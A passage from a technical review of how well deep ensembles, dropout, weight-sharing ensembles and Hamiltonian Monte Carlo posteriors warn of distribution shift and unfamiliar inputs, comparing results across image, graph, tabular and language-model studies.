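| Deep ensemble | km | km |

Dropout and ensembles therefore need the same computation per prediction for the same k, but dropout needs less storage and training because it uses one trained network instead of k. In practice, k may differ a lot between the methods. For the photograph tests, Ovadia and colleagues used 128 dropout passes but only ten networks, so each dropout prediction took nearly 13 times as much computation as an ensemble prediction. Most of the gain for both methods came from about the first five passes or networks.

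Temperature scaling needs almost no more computation than a single network, and it is a reasonable choice where the data will hardly change. But it sets its correction on familiar data, and on the advertising data this made the Brier score under shift worse than with no correction.

### Ensembles that share weights

Several methods try to keep the benefit of an ensemble while storing little more than one network. BatchEnsemble, from 2020, stores one shared weight matrix W per layer and gives each member i two short lists of numbers, rᵢ and sᵢ. The member's weight in row a and column b is

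W[a, b] · rᵢ[a] · sᵢ[b]

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five separate networks need 5 million weights. BatchEnsemble needs 1 million shared weights plus 2,000 numbers per member, or 1.01 million in all. Sharing so many weights could keep the members from making different predictions.

Two papers from January 2026 reached opposite conclusions. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the most severe corruptions and on images of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes.

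| Method | Calibration error, corrupted | AUROC, house numbers | Disagreement, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.323 | 0.893 | none |
| Dropout | 0.251 | 0.884 | 0.122 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.308 | 0.888 | 0.010 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.206 | 0.924 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble behaved almost like a single network, and its members hardly disagreed. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the members' weights were also nearly identical.

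Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, compared BatchEnsemble with deep ensembles on tabular data and time series instead of images. BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles overall with far fewer weights (7,584 against 46,100 for predicting income from census data). The researchers then created a shift by removing extreme values of two important features from the training data. On California house prices, epistemic variance rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and from 0.001 to 0.386 for the deep ensemble. The deep ensemble thus gave a much stronger warning, although the two methods made errors of about the same size.

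Blørstad and colleagues suspect that image networks are the problem, because their convolutional layers already reuse the same weights across the picture and leave less room for variety. They concede that this doesn't explain the digit experiment, which used a network without such layers. Zamyatin and colleagues point to scale instead, because the original BatchEnsemble study used larger networks and trained them for 250 to 375 passes through the data, while they trained theirs for 75.

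Results on hospital images make the convolution explanation look even weaker. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to find cancer in lymph node tissue, then tested them on images from two other hospitals with different scanners. They rejected the inputs with the most disagreement between predictions and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. The deep ensemble scored 0.958, while BatchEnsemble and two other shared-weight methods scored between 0.969 and 0.970. Dropout scored 0.951, but its results varied so much between training runs that its gap from the deep ensemble means little.

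Wang and colleagues designed their study to compare measures of uncertainty, not to rank methods, so this result doesn't prove that sharing weights is better. It does show that versions that need less computation can work on a realistic shift. The choice of measure also affects how well a detector works. When they used the same deep ensembles to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, the usual disagreement measure had an AUROC of 0.782, while a measure based on the range of probabilities that the members gave each class reached 0.845. Changing the measure helped more than switching from dropout (0.729) to an ensemble.

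### Whether disagreement adds anything

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found little support in their tests for the usual explanation of these results, which is that separately trained networks agree where they have data and diverge elsewhere.

They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as U = 1 − Σ p², which is 0 when one class has probability 1 and grows as the probability spreads out. For this measure,

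U of the ensemble = disagreement + average U of the members

where disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. Disagreement was indeed higher on shifted images than on familiar ones. But shifted images are also harder, so each network is less certain about them on its own. Abe and colleagues therefore compared familiar and shifted images with the same average U. If disagreement were a separate signal of unfamiliarity, it should have been higher for the shifted images. It was nearly the same. Across ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, the differences were at most a few percentage points, and some were not statistically significant.

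They then asked whether one larger network could replace an ensemble. An ensemble of four small networks and a single wider network had the same Brier scores, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of it. The two approaches also helped on largely the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new version. More generally, an ensemble performed on shifted data as expected for a single network that did equally well on familiar data.

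This is a strong objection to reading disagreement as a pure measure of what the networks have not learned, but a weaker one to using ensembles. Abe and colleagues agree that an ensemble improves on its own members, and they note that training a single network to match one is not always straightforward. Ovadia and colleagues had tried networks with twice as many filters per layer and found no gain in accuracy or calibration under medium or severe shift. A larger network is therefore not a dependable substitute for an ensemble. The two results may still be compatible, since Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that already matched the ensemble on familiar data, while Ovadia and colleagues simply widened theirs.

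The objection also does not settle the case of unknown classes, because the shifted datasets that Abe and colleagues used were new photographs of known classes or corrupted versions of old ones. In the experiment by Zamyatin and colleagues, the deep ensemble detected house numbers better than a single network of the same size, with an AUROC of 0.924 against 0.893. They did not test a larger single network, so it is unclear how much of that gain requires an ensemble.

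### Graph networks, where members barely disagree

Most of the evidence for deep ensembles comes from images and does not apply to every kind of network. Graph neural networks process linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule or the sensors on a road network, by repeatedly combining each item's features with those of its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested ensembles of five networks on eight datasets of linked items in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*

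In earlier image benchmarks, ensembles typically raised the likelihood of the correct answer by about 20% over a single network. The gain was below 1% on graph classification and usually about 5% on graph regression, mostly because averaging made the regression predictions themselves slightly more accurate. The gains were no larger under shift.

In the worst case, road traffic, the networks had to estimate speeds at places without measurements. The table shows their negative log-likelihood, where lower is better.

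| Method | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Same average and spread for every place | 1.37 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.39 |
| Variational Bayesian graph network | 1.32 |
| Gaussian process on the road graph | 0.98 |

The ensemble did much worse than a method that ignores its input. Its uncertainty was low almost everywhere and was sometimes highest where it had training data.

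Vieira and colleagues traced the agreement to the way graph networks combine neighbouring items, which makes predictions change smoothly from one item to the next. All members fit the training items, so they barely disagree on them. Smooth predictions also limit how much disagreement can grow between neighbours, except at items poorly connected to the training data. They proved a bound of this kind for predictions about individual items. The members' weights still differed, so different weights do not guarantee different predictions.

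### Language models and their adapters

Training five copies of a large language model is rarely affordable, but researchers have released some smaller models in several versions that differ only in their random start. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, used these and other pairs of similar models to measure how disagreement changes with size. They split the average model's avoidable error into two parts:

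avoidable error = (average loss of members − loss of ensemble) + (loss of ensemble − lowest possible loss)

The left bracket is the error that the members' disagreement reveals. The right bracket is the error they share, which comparing them cannot reveal. Suppose the members' average loss is 1.5, the ensemble's loss is 1.4 and the lowest possible loss is 1.0. Disagreement then reveals only 0.1 of the 0.5 in avoidable error, or a fifth.

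In the public model families, a tenfold increase in size cut the disagreement by roughly 24% to 37% and the shared error by roughly 42% to 53%, so disagreement makes up a growing share of the total. This result depends on an estimate of the lowest possible loss, which nobody can measure directly. If the result holds, ensembles should become more competitive with a single larger model as models grow, which would weaken the objection of Abe and colleagues at large scale. Disagreement was also higher on chess games, chemical formulas, written music and formal proofs than on ordinary web text, so it still gave some indication that material was unfamiliar.

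An option that needs fewer computing resources is to keep one language model fixed and train several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. The most common kind is LoRA. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes LoRA ensembles as keeping much of the accuracy and calibration of deep ensembles with a fraction of the resources, though this summarises earlier work and is not a new test. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that when they trained models together for longer before letting them diverge, the models disagreed less. This is a reason for caution about LoRA ensembles, because their members share all their original training.

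Even for fine-tuning, an ensemble takes about three times the memory and training time of one ordinary adapter, according to *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026). The paper's own method, which learns a distribution over a single adapter's weights, takes 1.003 times the memory and 1.23 times the training time.

Such savings are of little use if the uncertainty estimates fail on unfamiliar questions. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) includes results for C-LoRA, another method that avoids training an ensemble, on a language model with 8 billion weights. Its calibration error was 6.5% on questions like those it had trained on and 6% to 7% on two similar sets, so testing on mildly different questions would not have revealed that the error rose to 26% on chemistry questions and 30% on physics questions. Accuracy fell from 87% to 46% and 40% on those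 two subjects.

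## Whether a more accurate Bayesian posterior gives better warnings

Dropout, mean-field inference and the Laplace approximation all replace the posterior with something simpler. Their disappointing results could come from a poor approximation, in which case better sampling should help, or from the posterior itself predicting badly on unfamiliar inputs. Telling these apart requires weights drawn from the posterior of a realistic network. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, came about as close as anyone can to obtaining them by using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which takes too much computation for practical use.

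### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

HMC treats a setting of the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape. The height is the negative logarithm of the posterior density, so probable settings lie low. Each draw takes three steps:

1. Give the ball a random push.
2. Simulate its frictionless slide in many tiny steps. Each step needs the slope of the landscape, which takes a full pass through the training data.
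3. Compare the ball's total energy before and after. A perfect simulation would conserve it. If the energy has risen by E, keep the new position with probability exp(−E) and otherwise go back to the old one.

Ordinary training settles on one set of weights with low loss. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) keeps the weights moving by repeatedly giving them random momentum, and over a long enough run it spends time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability.

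The second step takes nearly all the computation. Izmailov and colleagues used a prior variance of 0.2 and set the length of each slide to π/2 times the prior's standard deviation, or about 0.70. With steps of 0.00001, one slide takes 70,248 steps. They ran three chains on CIFAR-10, discarded the first 50 draws of each and kept the next 240, which gave 720 weight samples. The 870 slides required about 61 million passes through the training data, compared with a few hundred for ordinary training. They ran the work on 512 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks).

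No finite sampling run guarantees that the samples represent the whole posterior, so researchers usually check whether separate chains give the same results. On CIFAR-10, the chains gave nearly the same values for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, although some weights still differed between chains. The samples are therefore a better guide to the posterior's predictions than to its weights.

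### Better on familiar images, worse on corrupted ones

The table shows accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and on corrupted versions of them, averaged over all types and strengths of corruption. Agreement is the share of ordinary test images for which a method and HMC predict the same class; the figure for HMC compares one chain with the other two. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is a sampler that needs less computation than HMC. It adds noise to ordinary training steps and saves the weights at intervals.

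| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |

HMC outperformed even an ensemble of 50 networks on familiar images. It was also slightly better at detecting unknown classes when Izmailov and colleagues used low confidence as the warning. Its AUROC was 0.857 on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs from other classes, and 0.881 on house numbers, compared with 0.853 for the ensemble on both.

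These gains are small compared with what the purpose-built Mahalanobis detector achieved. It fits Gaussian clusters to the network's internal features for the training images and measures how far a new image falls from them. It reached 0.882 on CIFAR-100 and 0.991 on house numbers. However, such detectors can lose their advantage outside the conditions they were trained on. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods at detecting corrupted ImageNet photographs. The Mahalanobis detector came first at the second of five corruption strengths, the one used to train it, but no longer had an advantage at the third.

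On corrupted images, HMC was the least accurate method, nearly tied with a single network. With the strongest pixelation, which still left the objects recognisable to a person, HMC's accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for a single network. A refined version of SGLD agreed with HMC more often than plain SGLD did (on 92.7% of ordinary images), but it was less accurate than plain SGLD on corrupted images, at 76.4%. This suggests that the low accuracy comes from the posterior itself rather than from a poor approximation of it.

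Poor accuracy might be tolerable if confidence falls with it, because the low confidence would serve as a warning. The follow-up study, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), gives some support to this. On a smaller network, HMC had a better average calibration error and log-likelihood than a single network. But under severe corruption it was much worse than an ensemble on both measures, and for pixelation and one kind of noise it was also worse than the single network.

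### Weights that the training data never test

The follow-up study traced the failure to weights that have no effect on the network's output for the training data. In the standard set of handwritten digits, many pixels near the edge are black (value 0) in every training image. The network multiplies the weights on those pixels by 0, so their values don't affect how well it fits the labels, and their posterior distribution is the same as their prior. If noise brightens the edge of a test image, each network sampled from the posterior multiplies that noise by weights drawn at random from the prior.

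Suppose 100 such pixels rise to an intensity of 1, and each weight has a prior variance of 0.2. The pixels add the sum of 100 random weights to the input of a hidden unit. The variance of that sum is 100 × 0.2 = 20, so its standard deviation is about 4.5. With the prior variance of 0.01 that the follow-up study used for digits, the variance of the sum would be 1. Izmailov and colleagues proved that, under some conditions, a bright enough pixel of this kind determines the class that a sampled network predicts, whatever the rest of the image contains.

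Ordinary training avoids this because weight decay pushes the unused weights to zero, so the noise has no effect. On digits with added noise, a single network was 70.6% accurate, mean-field inference 62.5% and HMC 43.2%, although all three were about 98% accurate on clean digits.

Black pixels are only the simplest case. Suppose two neighbouring pixels x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training image. Their contribution to a hidden unit is

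w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)

The last term is always 0 in training, so the data constrain the sum of the two weights but not their difference. When noise makes the pixels unequal, the random difference between the weights affects the output. The same happens with any linear combination of inputs that stays constant in training. In convolutional networks, the combination must be constant across all the small patches that the first layer processes.

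Two further experiments fit this explanation. In one, adding noise along the 50 directions in which the training digits vary least made HMC worse but hardly affected a single network, while noise along the 50 directions in which they vary most hurt both about equally. The other varied the size of the training set, since a very small one also leaves many directions untested. With 50 training digits, HMC was 53.4% accurate on ordinary test digits and a single network 66.4%. With 1,000, both were about 90% accurate.

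The methods that need less computation largely avoid this problem because they stay close to ordinary training. A deep ensemble averages networks whose unused weights are near zero, and dropout switches off parts of one such network. Mean-field inference can reproduce the black-pixel fault, but its independent Gaussians cannot fix the sum of two weights while leaving their difference free. Its narrow fit makes it overconfident in gaps between training data but partly protects it here.

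This protection also makes an ensemble less useful as a warning. If every member gives the edge pixels a weight of zero, brightening those pixels causes no disagreement. The ensemble still classifies the digit correctly but gives no sign of the change, while HMC's predictions respond to the change and may be wrong.

### A prior that follows the data

Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that reduces the randomness only where the training data do not vary. For the first layer's weights, they replaced the usual equal variances with

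prior variance along a direction = α × (variance of the training inputs along it) + ε

where α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. A direction that never varies in training gets a variance of only ε, so noise along it has little effect.

On CIFAR-10, the new prior improved HMC's accuracy under most corruptions, especially noise, and brought it close to that of a deep ensemble. HMC with this prior was also the only Bayesian variant tested that consistently matched the ensemble on log-likelihood and calibration error. But it still did worse than a single network on images with altered contrast, and for convolutional networks on digits, the new prior helped little without a second one. The new prior also cannot help with a misleading feature that does vary in training. In one test, ten pixels revealed the correct digit during training but not afterwards, and the new prior lowered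 a fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%.

### Cold posteriors

A year before the HMC results, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had already questioned the posterior on familiar data. They found that it predicted worse than ordinary training, and that a sharpened version did much better. The sharpened, or "cold", posterior is

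p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T), with T below 1

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. At T = 0.5 a setting that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable, as if each piece of evidence counted double. They asked why anyone should approximate the true posterior more accurately if it needs sharpening.

Izmailov and colleagues replied that the effect comes largely from data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of each image). When they ran the earlier study's code without augmentation, the cold posterior's advantage disappeared. They argue that altered copies act as extra data, which the standard posterior does not count properly, and that sharpening compensates for this. On film reviews, where they used no augmentation, T = 1 gave better accuracy and log-likelihood than any other temperature they tried.

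The reply is convincing for familiar data without augmentation. But engineers commonly use augmentation for images, and that study left open how to include it in an HMC run. Sharpening the posterior also doesn't solve the problem under shift. In the follow-up study, a temperature of T = 0.01 helped against noise but made HMC worse on brightened and striped digits, with little change on average.

### Whether a deep ensemble is Bayesian

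Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) disagreed with that label in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*. They consider a method Bayesian if it averages over many settings of the weights instead of using one, and they argue that an ensemble does this effectively because its members reach quite different solutions.

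Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, worked out when a deep ensemble approximates a Bayesian posterior. With weight decay, each trained network sits at a local peak of a posterior that has a Gaussian prior. An ensemble of M networks then approximates that posterior by putting probability 1/M on each of M peaks and none elsewhere. They call this crude because a real peak has some width. Replacing each point with a narrow Gaussian increases the epistemic uncertainty.

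The HMC results partly support Wilson and Izmailov. The ensemble predicted the same class as HMC on 91.5% of ordinary images, while mean-field inference, which everyone accepts as Bayesian, did so on 88.8%. On corrupted images, however, the ensemble's agreement with HMC fell to 79.3%, while HMC chains still agreed with each other on 86.0%. Since HMC did so badly on those images, the ensemble's robustness there comes partly from departing from the posterior and cannot come from being close to it.

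### Whether disagreement measures missing knowledge

A more basic criticism is that ensemble disagreement does not measure epistemic uncertainty at all. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, first argues that epistemic uncertainty as usually measured is not always the part that shrinks with more training data. Suppose someone tosses a coin once and hides the result. The result is the label for every type B input, while type A inputs have random labels unrelated to the coin. A model trained only on type A should predict 50/50 on type B. The usual measure counts this as 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, because knowing the result would remove it. No amount of type A data would reduce this uncertainty, but one labelled type B example would remove it entirely.

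One could object that people mean "more data of the right kind". Young accepts this but points out that many systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data. A milder form of the problem occurs when a small share η of the training inputs is of type B, since the uncertainty then falls only after on the order of 1/η examples.

For a warning system, the definition matters less than whether ensembles capture this uncertainty. Young tested eight small networks on a version in which type B labels match the coin 90% of the time, so the correct epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits. Disagreement among the networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 at the end, because every network learned the same 50/50 answer. Samples from the true posterior would have split between 90/10 and 10/90. The total uncertainty of a 50/50 answer is still 1 bit, so a system that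 used total uncertainty would give a warning.

That experiment applies to networks trained across many simulated problems, each with its own hidden coin. A deep ensemble normally trains on one fixed dataset, and for this case Young proved a result about linear models without weight decay:

ensemble variance = α²d²

exact posterior variance = τ²d²

Here d is the length of the part of the new input that is perpendicular to all the training inputs, α is the scale of the random initial weights and τ is the scale of the prior. If α is a tenth of τ, the ensemble's variance is 100 times too small. Young concludes that disagreement reflects the training procedure and not missing knowledge. That conclusion seems too strong for detection, because both formulas contain d² and so rank inputs in the same order, and AUROC depends only on the order. Weight decay is a more serious worry, because it would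 shrink the leftover initial weights and therefore the disagreement, as it does for black pixels.

The best defence of ensembles comes from Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They proved that, under certain assumptions, disagreement among networks trained on randomly reweighted versions of the dataset approaches the correct Bayesian value as the dataset grows. They then split this disagreement into a part due to the reweighting and a part due to training randomness (random starts and shuffling). On four image and text tasks, the reweighting part was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the training randomness part. Disagreement in an ordinary deep ensemble closely tracked the training randomness part, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96.

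The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Jain and Bates assume that enough data would identify the right model. That assumption fails in Young's example, and Jain and Bates concede that it is doubtful for deep networks. Their test inputs also resembled the training data. Their results are a good reason to trust an ensemble's disagreement on familiar kinds of input, but they don't show whether to trust it on unfamiliar ones.

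### Separating missing knowledge from noise

Disagreement that responds to missing knowledge is still of limited use if it also rises whenever an image is ambiguous. Mucsányi and colleagues computed the epistemic and aleatoric parts of uncertainty for twelve methods on ImageNet, including dropout and deep ensembles. The two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method, so they carried nearly the same information. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer in the training data, but the researchers estimated that this accounts for at most 0.45. The correlation fell to 0.15 when they paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with the Mahalanobis detector, which did not respond to ambiguity.

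Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, found less of a problem. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated artificial outputs from known distributions over functions, so that they could calculate the correct uncertainties. The true posterior variance and the true noise themselves had a correlation of 0.42. The correlation was 0.36 for the estimates from deep ensembles and 0.50 for those from dropout, both fairly close to the true value. But the tasks were all regression, in which a network can predict the noise as a separate output. In classification, both uncertainties are calculated from the same class probabilities, which may be why they are harder to separate.

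The verdict also depends on what one counts as epistemic. Wizgall and colleagues prefer a measure that includes the model's own error:

epistemic uncertainty = posterior variance + (posterior mean − model's prediction)²

If the correct posterior has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and the model predicts 5, the epistemic uncertainty is 1 + (5 − 2)² = 10. By this standard, both methods mixed the two kinds of uncertainty more than they should, especially dropout. All 17 methods in the study also tracked the variance better than this total, so they tended to miss cases where the model was systematically wrong.

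Methods that estimated epistemic uncertainty well did not always detect unfamiliar inputs well either. When Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and used red wines as the unfamiliar inputs, deep ensembles had an AUROC of 0.968 and dropout 0.937, but a simple measure of distance from the training data scored higher, at 0.982. When they compared only red and white wines equally far from the training data, ensembles came first with 0.666 and dropout fell to 0.528. The two methods that had estimated epistemic uncertainty best, both based on Gaussian processes, scored about 0.54. A classifier trained on labelled examples of both wines reached 0.954 on the same comparison, so the measurements contained much information about the difference between the wines that none of the uncertainty estimates used.
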